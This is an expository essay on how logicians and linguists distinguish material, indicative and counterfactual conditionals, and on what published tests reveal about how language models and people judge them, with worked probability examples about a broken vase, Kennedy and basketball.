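# Do Language Models Distinguish Material, Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals?

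## What are the three readings of "if", and where do they disagree?

A conditional is a sentence that joins two clauses with "if". The "if" part is the antecedent (A) and the "then" part is the consequent (B). Logicians, philosophers and linguists have proposed many rules for deciding whether a conditional is true or how probable it is, and most of the debate concerns three readings. A material conditional is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case, so it is equivalent to "not-A or B". An indicative conditional ("if A is so, B is so") is about what holds, supposing that A is in fact true. A counterfactual conditional ("if A had been so, B would have been so") is about what would have held if the facts about A had been different.

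Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text in which people use "if" in all these ways. A model might evaluate all such sentences by one rule or by several. To find out which, we can examine its answers and the numbers it computes to produce them, but neither helps much without cases where the rules give different results.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who in 1970 compared two sentences about Kennedy's assassination. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few people accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" unless they believe in a conspiracy that had a second gunman ready. The two sentences differ only in their verb forms.

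*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) explains the difference between the two sentences by whether Kennedy's death is assumed. To judge the "didn't" sentence, a person keeps the knowledge that somebody killed Kennedy, supposes that Oswald didn't, and concludes that someone else did. To judge the "hadn't" sentence, the same person goes back to before the shot, supposes that Oswald doesn't fire, and works out what would happen next. Kennedy's death is no longer assumed, so he lives if there is no second gunman.

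The "didn't" sentence appeals even to people who have no doubts about Oswald's guilt. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, considers a convinced "Warrenite", someone who believes the official finding that Oswald acted alone. She accepts the sentence because, under the supposition, she gives up Oswald's guilt but keeps the more firmly established fact that somebody killed Kennedy. She can't give up that fact in an indicative supposition. "If nobody had killed Kennedy, Johnson wouldn't have become president" is sensible, but "If nobody killed Kennedy, Johnson didn't become president" is absurd, since everyone knows that he did.

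Adams's pair has no numbers in it, so here is an example with probabilities. A vase is broken, and exactly one person broke it. The probability that Ana did is 0.95, and the probability that Ben did is 0.05. If Ana broke it, there is a 0.02 chance that Ben would have broken it had she not. Nothing else would have broken it. The antecedent A is "Ana didn't break it", and the two consequents are "Ben did" and "it is intact". In the counterfactual, the consequents become "Ben would have" and "it would be intact".

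### The material conditional

The truth value of a material conditional depends on the truth values of its parts and on nothing else.

| A | B | "If A, B" |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Gottlob Frege built this rule into his new logic in 1879, and it has been in textbooks ever since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) shows why no other truth table is a serious candidate. A conditional with a true antecedent and a false consequent must be false, because otherwise we couldn't safely infer B from A and "if A, B". The conditional must be true in the other three rows. For example, "If it's a square, it has four sides" is true of a hidden figure whether the figure is a square, some other rectangle or a triangle, and these three shapes cover the three rows. If a conditional's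 truth depends only on the truth values of its parts, every other conditional must be true in those rows too.

The last two rows cause most of the trouble because they make a conditional true whenever its antecedent is false, whatever the consequent. Logicians call this vacuous truth.

The probability follows from the table. A material conditional is true if A is false, and also if A and B are both true, so

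P(not-A or B) = P(not-A) + P(A) × P(B given A).

In the vase case, not-A is "Ana broke the vase", which has probability 0.95. The sum is 0.95 + 0.05 × 1 = 1 for "Ben did" and 0.95 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 for "it is intact". Anyone who judged by this rule would be 95% sure that if Ana didn't break the vase, it is intact, even though they can see the pieces on the floor.

### The indicative conditional

Frank Ramsey proposed a different procedure in 1929. Two people who argue over "if p, will q?" add p hypothetically to what they already believe and argue about q on that basis. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test, and Adams turned it into a theory with numbers: the degree to which a person should believe "if A, B" is the conditional probability of B given A,

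P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

The calculation excludes the cases in which A is false. If Ana didn't break the vase, the only remaining possibility is that Ben did, which has probability 0.05. So "Ben did" gets 0.05/0.05 = 1, and "it is intact" gets 0/0.05 = 0.

The same gap appears with an ordinary die. How likely is it that if the die lands even, it lands six? Most people would answer one in three, which is the conditional probability. The truth table gives two in three, because a roll of 1, 3 or 5 also makes the sentence true.

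The formula fails when P(A) is zero, because it divides by P(A). Norman (2014), in *Probability Distinguishes Different Types of Conditional Statements*, writes x for the probability of A and y for that of B given A, and leaves the conditional probability as xy/x without cancelling. When x is zero, this becomes 0/0, which has no particular value, whereas the probability of the material conditional, 1 − x + xy, becomes 1. The problem arises for the Warrenite, whose probability that Oswald is innocent may well be zero, although she still accepts the "didn't" sentence. Arló Costa's remedy is a richer probability function that ranks the possibilities to which she gives no weight. Another killer acting alone comes next after Oswald acting alone, followed by Oswald with a second killer. A world in which nobody killed Kennedy is beyond what she can suppose as a matter of fact.

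In general, P(B given A) can't be the probability that some statement, "if A, B", is true, as David Lewis proved in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a short argument for the same conclusion. Suppose there were such a statement. If "not-A or B" entails it, then it is true whenever A is false, so it must be probable whenever A is improbable. But P(B given A) can be low when A is improbable, as with "it is intact", where it is zero. If "not-A or B" does not entail it, then a person who is certain of "not-A or B" but unsure about A could still doubt the conditional, even though P(B given A) would be exactly 1.

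Some theorists respond by denying that a conditional states anything true or false. Krifka's *Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals in Commitment Spaces* develops a linguistic version of this view, in which a speaker who says "if A, B" asserts B only for the case where A holds. One point in its favour is that the main clause can be a question or a request, as in "If Fred was at the party, was it fun?". But conditionals also fit easily into reports of belief, such as "Wilma believes that if Fred was there, it was fun", where one expects a proposition, so Krifka needs an extra device to handle these reports.

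Bruno de Finetti's 1936 account keeps truth values but allows a conditional to have none. "If A, B" is true when A and B are both true, false when A is true and B is false, and void when A is false, as a bet on a race is void if the race never takes place. The probability that the conditional is true, given that it is not void, therefore equals P(B given A). "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" is true with probability 0.05 and void with probability 0.95, so it is certain to be true given that it is not void. People in truth-table experiments often judge conditionals in this way.

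Robert Stalnaker tried to keep full truth conditions. In 1968 he proposed that "if A, B" is true when B holds in the possible world where A is true and which otherwise differs least from the actual one. If A is actually true, that world is the actual one. For indicatives, he later added that the chosen world must be one the conversation leaves open, provided that A is true in some open world. In the vase case, everyone takes for granted that the vase is broken and that Ana or Ben broke it, so Ben broke it in every open world where Ana didn't. The conditional ending in "Ben did" is therefore true and the one ending in "it is intact" is false, in agreement with the conditional probabilities.

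In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, intuition and Stalnaker's account give a conditional different probabilities. Someone picks a straw at random from 100, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The conditional is "if the straw is over 10 cm, it's under 15 cm." Only one of the ten straws over 10 cm is under 15 cm, so the intuitive probability is 10%. On Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true if the straw picked is a 10 cm one, because the most similar world with a longer straw is presumably one with the 11 cm straw. The 90% chance of picking a 10 cm straw plus the 1% chance of picking the 11 cm straw makes 91%. A defender of Stalnaker can dispute this count, because he never fully specified similarity. The truth table also gives 91%, so that answer wouldn't show which of the two rules a person or model followed.

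### The counterfactual conditional

Nobody seriously proposes the truth table for counterfactuals, because most counterfactuals people utter have false antecedents, and the table would make all of those vacuously true. Lewis's 1973 analysis instead makes a counterfactual with antecedent A and consequent B true, roughly, when B holds in all the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) most similar to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives his two formal conditions on similarity. The first is that any two worlds can be compared in their closeness to the actual world, with ties allowed. The second is that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself, so a counterfactual with a true antecedent is true exactly when its consequent is true.

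The analysis explains a pattern that the truth table cannot. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" may be true while "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. The closest worlds with a struck match have air in them, and the closest worlds with a struck match and no oxygen are further out. Under the truth table, by contrast, adding a condition to the antecedent of a true conditional always leaves it true. (Adams's indicative also blocks that inference, so the pattern separates the material reading from both of the others without separating those two from each other.)

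The weak point is deciding which worlds count as similar. Krifka recalls a puzzle by Pavel Tichý in which Jones always wears his hat when it rains and leaves it to chance when it doesn't. It is raining, so he is wearing his hat. Intuitively, we can't say that he would be wearing it if it were not raining. Yet a dry world in which he wears the hat is more similar to the actual world than a dry world in which he doesn't.

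Pearl replaces similarity with mechanism. A structural model consists of variables, an equation for each that fixes its value from the others, and a set of background conditions that the model does not explain. A person who wants the probability of a counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Infer the background: update the probabilities of the background conditions on everything known about what actually happened.
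2. Change A: delete the equation that normally fixes the antecedent, and set the antecedent to the supposed value.
3. Predict B: run the altered model forward.

In the hat puzzle, today's rain gives no evidence about whether Jones would have happened to wear his hat on a dry day, so the procedure correctly leaves that to chance. Pearl grants that the evidence is mixed on whether the theory describes how people think. But the theory can still compute a definite answer from a definite story, which is all the vase example requires.

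Step one yields three background states: Ana broke the vase and Ben would have broken it in her place (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019); Ana broke it and Ben would not have (0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931); or Ben broke it (0.05). Step two removes Ana from each state. In step three, Ben breaks the vase in the first and third states, with a total probability of 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069, and the vase survives in the second, with probability 0.931. The table gives the verdict on "Ben did" before the slash and on "it is intact" after it.

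| What happened | Probability | Material | Indicative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana broke it; Ben would have | 0.019 | true / true | void / void | true / false |
| Ana broke it; Ben would not have | 0.931 | true / true | void / void | false / true |
| Ben broke it | 0.05 | true / false | true / false | true / false |
| Probability of the conditional | | 1 / 0.95 | 1 / 0 | 0.069 / 0.931 |

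Distinguishing the three readings takes both consequents, because the material and indicative readings both give "Ben did" a 1, and the material and counterfactual readings give "it is intact" values within 0.02 of each other. The material reading rates both consequents high, the indicative rates only "Ben did" high, and the counterfactual rates only "it is intact" high. Oddly, the material reading gives 1 and 0.95 to two consequents that exclude each other, while on the other two readings their values sum to 1. A respondent who endorses both conditionals may be applying the truth table or may simply be agreeing with whatever is presented, and the vase case doesn't show which.

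### Is ordinary "if" material after all?

The material analysis of indicatives has serious defenders, even though the 0.95 for an intact vase seems to refute it. Their best argument uses an example in which two balls are in a bag, and all anyone knows about their colour is that at least one is red. That is enough to conclude that if the first ball isn't red, the second is, so the "if" seems to follow from the "or" alone. The truth table makes this inference valid. Any rule that allows a conditional to be false in some cases where its antecedent is false has trouble accounting for the inference. Conditional probability supports it, but only for a person who is certain of the "or".

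The objections to the material reading come from uncertain beliefs. Someone can think that the Republicans will probably lose an election and reject the idea that if they win, they will double income tax. These opinions are ordinary, but on the material reading they are badly inconsistent, because a probable loss makes the conditional probable. True consequents cause a similar problem. A colleague can be nearly sure that Sue is lecturing now and still reject the claim that if she had a bad accident on the way in, she is lecturing now.

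In lectures of 1967, Paul Grice explained the oddity by how conversation works. Someone who knows that John is in the pub and says "He's either in the pub or in the library" tells the truth but misleads, because a helpful speaker would have said the more informative thing. Grice held that "If he's not in the pub, he's in the library" is true and misleading in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that he was right about "or" and wrong about "if". A person who is sure that John is in the pub cannot consistently disbelieve the "or" sentence, but she can rationally disbelieve the "if" sentence. The problem therefore arises in what people believe, even before they say anything. Negated conditionals are harder still for Grice to explain. "It's not the case that if it's a pentagon, it has six sides" is a safe remark about an unseen figure, yet on the truth table it entails that the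 figure is a pentagon. Grice explained why people avoid saying some true things, but not why they would confidently say something that the material reading makes doubtful.

Frank Jackson made the extra ingredient part of the word's meaning. He compared "if" to "but", which has the truth conditions of "and" plus a signal of contrast. "If", he proposed, has the truth conditions of the material conditional plus a signal that the speaker's belief in that conditional is robust, meaning that it stays probable given A. A conditional is then fit to assert exactly when P(B given A) is high. The analogy is imperfect, however, because people recognise "Even Gödel understood truth-functional logic" as true but out of place, and no one who expects the Republicans to lose sees the income-tax conditional that way.

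In a 2020 book, Timothy Williamson concedes still more. He accepts that people judge conditionals by supposing the antecedent, but he considers this a quick and usually reliable heuristic, and holds that a conditional's real truth conditions are those of the truth table. His evidence is a case in which supposition fails. Several warning lights at a nuclear plant share a detector. If the detector works, they all show red when the core is overheating and green when it isn't; if it has failed, each light shows a colour at random. One engineer sees a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. Both have reasoned well, but a controller who trusts them can't accept both reports by supposition. If she takes the reports as material conditionals, they jointly imply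 that the detector has failed, which is correct.

Suppose a road has a 0.2 chance of being impassable if it snows. When the chance of snow is 0.5, the material conditional "if it snows, the road will be impassable" has a probability of 0.6. If the chance of snow drops to 0.25 and nothing else changes, that probability rises to 0.8. A heuristic seems unreliable if its errors grow as the antecedent becomes less likely.

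The most recent defence, Gheorghiu's (2026) *In Defence of the Material Conditional*, applies the truth table only to lawlike indicatives, which mean "B whenever A". "If the barometer needle falls, there will be a storm" describes a correlation that holds in meteorology, whether or not the needle falls this afternoon. Gheorghiu distinguishes truth in a theory, which means that the conditional follows from background assumptions, from truth in a model, which is determined by the rows of the truth table. On this view, "If unicorns exist, then 2 + 2 = 4" sounds absurd because no sensible theory covers both unicorns and arithmetic, so people fall back on the rows.

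This is persuasive about barometers, but it no longer relies on the truth table's notion of a true conditional. A conditional follows from a theory if its consequent holds in every case the theory allows where its antecedent is true, which is a stronger requirement than being true on the actual row of the truth table. Suppose the theory is that exactly one of Ana and Ben broke the vase. "If Ana didn't break it, Ben did" follows from this theory, but "If Ana didn't break it, it is intact" does not, so Gheorghiu's criterion agrees with the indicative verdicts and conflicts with the 0.95.

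Jackson and Williamson both expect ordinary speakers to judge by conditional probability, whatever "if" strictly means. They disagree with Adams's followers about truth conditions but predict much the same behaviour. A language model that had learned human habits with "if" should therefore rate the conditional about the intact vase near 0. An answer near 0.95 would mean that the model had learned the material reading taught in logic textbooks, or that it was following some cruder habit.

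### The grammar and the rule

So far each reading has come with its usual grammar, and the two are easy to confuse. A conditional's form is its wording, such as "didn't … did" in one of Adams's sentences and "hadn't … would have" in the other. Its reading is the rule someone uses to work out its truth or probability. The material reading has no verb forms of its own and can be stated without an "if". The form can also change while the reading stays the same. A man outside a shaky building says, "If you go in, you will get hurt." After the roof falls in, he adds, "If you had gone in, you would have got hurt. I told you so." He plainly takes himself to be repeating his claim.

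Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true antecedent. Alan Ross Anderson gave the standard example in 1951. A doctor might say that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would be showing exactly the symptoms he does show, which supports the conclusion that Jones did take arsenic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) has a similar example about the Americas before Columbus, where intensive agriculture would have left certain marks on the landscape, and researchers find those marks. The grammar does reliably affect what a speaker may already have ruled out. "Bob never danced. If Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds odd, but "Bob never danced. If Bob had danced, Leland would have danced" is fine. Whether "had" also implies that the antecedent is false is a separate question.

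This makes a small difference in the vase example. Of the counterfactual's 0.069, 0.05 comes from the state in which Ben broke the vase and "Ana didn't break it" is true. A listener who takes "if Ana hadn't broken it" to convey that Ana did will discard that state and answer 0.02. Others may keep the state but judge the conditional false in it. The same Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a world in which a lone fanatic other than Oswald shot Kennedy for private reasons, and it treats "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" as false there. Under Lewis's condition that the actual world is closest to itself, the sentence is true in that world, because Oswald didn't kill Kennedy and someone else did. If the entry's intuition also applies to the state in which Ben broke the vase, the figure falls to 0.019. All these answers are far from the indicative's 1, so the example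 still separates the two readings, but an experimenter shouldn't score 0.02 as a mistake.

Form and reading are even harder to separate inside a language model. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic that revise each one based on the tokens before it. From the final list it computes a probability for every possible next token. The lists it computes along the way are its activations, which researchers with access to the model can record or overwrite. "Had" and "would" are tokens, so the activations for Adams's two sentences will differ in any model, even one that judged both sentences by the truth table. A difference in activations is evidence of two readings only if it varies with the verdict, 1 in one case and 0.069 in the other, when the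 verbs stay the same.

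## Which inferences do language models draw from "if"?

The reading of "if" also determines which sentences follow from a conditional. For example, "if not-B, not-A" follows from "if A, B" on the material reading but not on the other two. An experimenter can therefore ask a model whether a conclusion follows from a premise and compare the answer with what each reading allows. The questions are short, and most need neither probabilities nor access to the model's activations.

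The three readings agree on most inference patterns from a first logic course, so those patterns can't show which reading a model follows. Modus ponens ("if A, B; A; so B") and modus tollens ("if A, B; not-B; so not-A") are valid on all three. Affirming the consequent ("if A, B; B; so A") and denying the antecedent ("if A, B; not-A; so not-B") are fallacies on all three. The readings disagree about the five patterns in the table below.

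On the material and counterfactual readings, a pattern is valid if the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. The indicative reading gives conditionals probabilities instead of truth values, so Adams used a different standard, which counts a pattern as valid if the conclusion must be close to certain when the premises are. Some patterns fail this standard but hold when the premises are completely certain and the conclusion's antecedent is still possible.

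| Pattern | Material | Indicative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraposition: if A, B; so if not-B, not-A | valid | only if the premise is certain | invalid |
| Strengthening the antecedent: if A, B; so if A and C, B | valid | only if the premise is certain | invalid |
| Or-to-if: not-A or B; so if A, B | valid | only if the premise is certain | invalid |
| Negated conditional: not (if A, B); so A and not-B | valid | invalid | invalid |
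| Nested modus ponens: if A, then if B, C; A; so if B, C | valid | only if the premises are certain | valid for Lewis, invalid for Pearl |

Stalnaker supplied the usual counterexample to contraposition in 1968. On a drizzly day it is reasonable to think that if it's raining, it's not raining hard, but absurd to conclude that if it's raining hard, it's not raining. With a 0.5 chance of rain and a 0.01 chance of heavy rain, the conditional probability is 0.98 for the premise and 0 for the conclusion. The truth table allows the inference because both sentences are false only when it's raining hard. The conclusion is no less absurd when the sentences use "had" and "would".

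His example for strengthening the antecedent was a match that will very probably light if it is struck, but not if it is soaked in water and then struck.

The vase case is a counterexample to or-to-if. "Ana broke it or it is intact" has a probability of 0.95, but "if Ana didn't break it, it is intact" has a conditional probability of 0. As with the two balls in the bag, the inference works when the "or" statement is certain. "Ana broke it or Ben did" has a probability of 1, and so does "if Ana didn't break it, Ben did". But "if Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have" gets only 0.069. Or-to-if is therefore especially useful for telling the indicative from the counterfactual, because the same premise, which contains no "if", supports the indicative but not the counterfactual.

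The pentagon example already counts against the truth-table reading of negated conditionals. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday and Mandelkern, 2024) adds the sentence "No student will fail if she studies hard". It denies a conditional about each student, so on the truth table it would imply that every student will study hard. Nobody would draw that conclusion, or conclude from "No student would have failed if she had studied hard" that every student did study hard.

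Vann McGee published a counterexample to nested modus ponens in 1985, though the inference looks safer than any of these. In Holliday and Mandelkern's version, only the Lakers, the Warriors and the Celtics can win a basketball championship. The Lakers are the favourites, and the Warriors are much better than the Celtics. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also likely that the Warriors won't win. Yet it isn't likely that if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. If the chances are 0.55 for the Lakers, 0.40 for the Warriors and 0.05 for the Celtics, the Warriors fail to win with probability 0.60, but the probability that the Celtics win given that the Lakers don't is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11. On the material reading, the conclusion means "the Lakers or the Celtics will win", which has a probability of 0.60, so the inference holds.

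The counterfactual version is valid on Lewis's analysis but not under Pearl's procedure. On Lewis's analysis, a counterfactual with a true antecedent is true exactly when its consequent is, even if the consequent is itself a conditional. To see how Pearl's procedure differs, suppose Ana broke the vase and Ben didn't, but he would have if she hadn't. If we remove Ben and then Ana, the vase survives, so the premise "if Ben hadn't broken it, then if Ana hadn't, it would be intact" is true. The other premise, that Ben didn't break it, is also true. But if we remove only Ana, Ben breaks the vase, so the conclusion "if Ana hadn't broken it, it would be intact" is false.

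### A test of 29 models

Holliday and Mandelkern wrote one example of each pattern by hand, mostly about who was at a wedding, and had Claude 2 write 19 more on other subjects. To stop models from relying on general knowledge, they also made 20 versions with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". They always asked whether we can infer the conclusion, and told the models to answer only "yes" or "no". The first version of the study covered a dozen models. The published version, which adds Zhang as an author, covers 29, including several versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

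The first version includes several checks on the method. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, made no qualitative difference. Replacing "infer" with "deduce" or "conclude" also made little difference, and the correlations between the answers were above 0.9. The rates of "yes" for sensible and invented words were also highly correlated, so on most patterns the models were responding to the form of the argument. Asking whether the form of argument was "logically valid" changed the answers more. Some models then accepted fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid inferences.

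On the simple patterns, many models did poorly when they had to answer immediately. Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 54% and 56.3%, and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 55.2%, while guessing would score 50%. Adding worked examples of other inferences to the prompt didn't help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer helped a great deal, and with it the GPT-4 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus reached at least 98.6%, and Llama 3 70B passed 90%.

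Fallacies accounted for a large share of the errors. In the first version, every larger model except GPT-4 often accepted both affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. Some small models avoided these mistakes but also rejected modus ponens, so they may just have tended to answer "no". Conditional perfection, the tendency to read "if A, B" as "B if and only if A", may explain the larger models' errors, since both fallacies are valid inferences on that reading. A model could strengthen the conditional in this way starting from any of the three readings.

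These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested four newer open-weight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and found them near-perfect on modus ponens and modus tollens. But the readings agree on both patterns, so a high score can't show which reading a model uses.

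### What the rejections show

Contraposition and strengthening are more informative. Holliday and Mandelkern report that the models largely agreed with human judgment in rejecting both, and conclude that language models, like ordinary speakers, don't interpret "if … then" as a material conditional. The appendix plots each model's answers as a bar without percentages, so the paper doesn't give exact rates of agreement.

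If they are right, many tests of logical ability mark correct answers as mistakes. They criticise a 2024 benchmark by Wan and colleagues for treating the material analysis as a standard of correct reasoning. Bao and Fu still make this assumption in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, which measures how models cope when the rules of a puzzle are reworded. They count both contraposition and replacing "if" with "or" as rewrites that preserve the logic. This is harmless if the model is meant to take every rule as certain, since the indicative reading then permits the same rewrites, but it would be a mistake for rules that hold only most of the time.

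The test sentences make the evidence for this conclusion weaker than it first appears. The appendix's charts for contraposition and strengthening cover what the authors call deviant instances, which are designed to show the pattern failing, like Stalnaker's examples about rain and matches. "If it's raining hard, it's not raining" is absurd whatever the premise. A model that ignored the premise and answered based only on whether the conclusion was believable would answer "no" and appear to have rejected contraposition.

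Invented words can't rule this out, since the rain example works only for someone who knows what "raining hard" means. A comparison with harmless instances would help. If a model rejects the inference about rain but accepts that if the flugel was not zargled, it was not blimmed, then the content of the rain example explains the rejection. There is some reason to expect this result, because the larger models mostly accepted modus tollens, and anyone who accepts it can reach the contrapositive by supposing not-B and concluding not-A.

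Accepting the harmless instances wouldn't show that a model reads "if" materially. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) considers strict implication, on which "if A, B" means that B holds in every A-world within some fixed set of possible worlds. Strengthening the antecedent is also valid on this reading, because if B holds in all the A-worlds, it holds in those where C is also true. Contraposition is valid too. A person who judges by conditional probability will also accept both patterns when the premise is certain, and it is natural to treat the premise as certain when a question begins "From 'if A, B', can we infer …".

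A defender of the material reading could also say that the models answered "no" because the premise was too strong to begin with. For Gheorghiu, a lawlike "if A, B" means "B whenever A". A match doesn't light every time someone strikes it, and mentioning water reminds us of that. The instructions didn't let the models explain their answers, so we can't rule out this explanation for the answers given without reasoning.

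Even if we set these objections aside, rejecting both patterns wouldn't show that a model uses the indicative reading. Both patterns are also invalid for counterfactuals, so a model that read every "if" as a counterfactual could give the same answers. The rejections are evidence against a model applying the truth table mechanically, since it would then have answered "yes" however absurd the conclusion, but a model could still apply the truth table and reject absurd conclusions.

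### Why did the best models accept McGee's argument?

Nested modus ponens gave the opposite result. Holliday and Mandelkern asked models whether it follows that the Celtics will probably win if the Lakers don't. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models that did best on the other patterns uniformly answered "yes", which is the correct answer on the material reading. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results substantially, but most of the best models still accepted the inference at high rates.

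The proposed explanation is that the models may have overgeneralised modus ponens, which is valid for simple sentences, to conditionals inside conditionals, where it can fail. The best evidence offered for this comes from arguments with "must" and "might". Suppose Fido is either inside or in the garden, and we don't know which. If he isn't inside, he must be in the garden. But it's not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. It doesn't follow that he is inside, even though the argument has the wording of modus tollens.

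Many models accepted arguments of this kind. Some of them rejected the same argument when the second premise was "he might not be in the garden", although they agreed that "might not" and "not must" are equivalent. The main difference is that the "must" version repeats the conditional's wording after "it's not the case that", as the textbook pattern does. Most models showed the same inconsistency with "Either Fido is inside or Fido must be in the garden", and so did the GPT-4 models, even with step-by-step reasoning. That sentence has no "if", so the inconsistency can't come from how the models read "if".

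Overgeneralisation is therefore a good explanation for the basketball answers, but the evidence for it is indirect. The authors don't report testing a version of McGee's argument that keeps its meaning but doesn't look like modus ponens. If models accepted the original and rejected the reworded version, the wording would be responsible. If they accepted both, the material reading could still explain their answers, and so could Lewis's rule, which also makes nested modus ponens valid.

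Two habits can explain all these answers, and neither requires a settled reading of "if". A model might accept arguments that look like a familiar valid form and reject arguments whose conclusions are plainly false. "If the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will" isn't plainly false until one compares the Celtics' chances with the Warriors'. Contraposition is also a familiar form, so the two habits conflict in the rain example, and the second would have to override the first. The harmless instances described above would test this explanation.

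The comparison with humans is also incomplete, because Holliday and Mandelkern compared the models with judgments reported by philosophers and linguists and left experiments with ordinary people for later work. McGee's argument is hard to assess quickly, and some people may accept it on first hearing for the same reason a model does.

### The patterns that would tell us more

The 20 patterns in the published appendix include neither or-to-if nor the negated conditional. Ozeki and colleagues' ten patterns omit both, along with contraposition, strengthening and McGee's argument. Their patterns do include the inference from "not-A" to "if A, B", and on one such question a reasoning model rewrote the conditional as "not-P or Q" and checked the truth table. A model that does this routinely should accept contraposition even in examples about rain, so the rejections from 2023–24 may not carry over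 to reasoning models.

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) comes close to testing or-to-if, with questions that express the same content using "or" and using "if". One premise is that Jane is possibly watching a show or John is possibly reading a book, and the other is that if Jane can't possibly be watching a show, John is possibly reading a book. These are equivalent on the material reading. Each question adds that Jane is possibly watching a show and asks whether it's impossible that John is reading. The right answer is "no" for both premises. A difference in error rates would be hard to interpret, though, because people often take "or" to mean "one or the other but not both" and "if" to mean "if and only if", and either interpretation leads to the wrong answer.

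A direct test could give the model three facts about the vase: it is broken, either Ana or Ben broke it, and Ben was very unlikely to break it if Ana didn't. The model would then answer two questions: does it follow that if Ana didn't break it, Ben did, and does it follow that if Ana hadn't broken it, Ben would have? A model that reads the first conditional as indicative and the second as counterfactual should answer "yes" and then "no". Answering "no" to both would suggest that it treats both as counterfactuals.

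Two "yes" answers would fit both the material and the indicative reading, but a further question can separate them. The experimenter tells the model that Ana very probably broke the vase, then asks whether it is very probable that if Ana didn't break it, it is intact. "Ana broke it or it is intact" is very probable, so the material reading requires "yes", while the indicative reading requires "no". Since the conclusion is absurd for a vase in pieces, the experimenter should also ask about a coin that will probably stay in someone's pocket. "It won't be flipped or it will land heads" is then very probable, but "if it is flipped, it will land heads" has a conditional probability of one half. Neither sentence is absurd, so a "no" is harder to attribute to the absurdity of the conclusion.

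## What do models say when the antecedent is false?

The three readings differ mainly when A is false, so a simple way to find out which one someone uses is to tell them A is false and ask about the conditional.

Suppose Ana has confessed, so it is now certain that she broke the vase.

| Consequent | Material | Indicative | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben did / Ben would have | true | void, or true on a supposition | true only if Ben would have broken it (0.02) |
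| it is intact / it would be intact | true | void, or false on a supposition | true only if Ben wouldn't have broken it (0.98) |

On de Finetti's account, both indicatives are void. The conditional probability is undefined because P(A) is now zero, but we can still suppose that the confession was false. The pieces are still on the floor, so in that case Ben did it. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, some psychologists therefore replace "void" with the value of P(B given A). The counterfactual depends on what Ben would have done, which the confession doesn't settle.

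Another way to test this is to ask a model whether "if A, B" follows from "not-A". On the material reading it always does, whatever B is, but on the indicative and counterfactual readings it generally doesn't. For example, "Ana broke it" is no reason to think that if she didn't, it is intact. This is a cleaner test than contraposition, which the indicative reading can also allow when the premise is certain. Here, certainty about the premise rules out the antecedent, so it can't justify a "yes" on the indicative reading.

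### How do people judge?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run truth-table experiments, which ask participants whether a described case makes a conditional true, makes it false or is irrelevant to it. Many participants choose "irrelevant" when the antecedent is false, which fits de Finetti's view that the conditional is then "void", but this answer is less common than it once seemed. *Possible Worlds Truth Table Task* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Collins and Klauer) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Schroyens in which "irrelevant" was a minority response overall. It was the most common answer only when both clauses were false, and then only in some versions of the task.

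Their own experiments compare several rules at once. In the first, 211 people saw pairs of photos taken by someone called Jack, such as a kitchen with a fruit bowl and a railroad station with a warning sign. They then saw one of the two again, say the kitchen, with a series of conditionals about it. Three of these began "If this is one of Jack's photos of a railroad station" and then mentioned the warning sign, the fruit bowl or a pair of bedside lamps, which were in neither photo. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "neither".

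All three conditionals are true under the truth table and void under de Finetti's account. Someone who supposes that the photo shows the station should accept only the conditional about the warning sign. The participants' probability estimates support this prediction. On that supposition, they gave the sign an average probability of 0.93, the fruit bowl 0.08 and the lamps 0.04.

When the conditionals used "had been" and "would have been", the most common answers matched the supposition. When they used "is", people disagreed. The researchers asked afterwards which photo the sentences were about. The 95 people who always chose the unseen station photo had mostly accepted the conditional about the sign and rejected the one about the bowl. The other 116 had mostly done the reverse, judging the consequent by the kitchen photo in front of them. A second experiment with 222 people found the same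 split, and over half of those who judged by the displayed photo said they had imagined that it showed the other place. In a third experiment, with 155 people, the researchers grouped participants by the rule that best fitted their answers. The largest group fitted Stalnaker's possible-worlds account, while smaller groups followed the truth table, answered "neither", or treated "if A, B" as "A and B".

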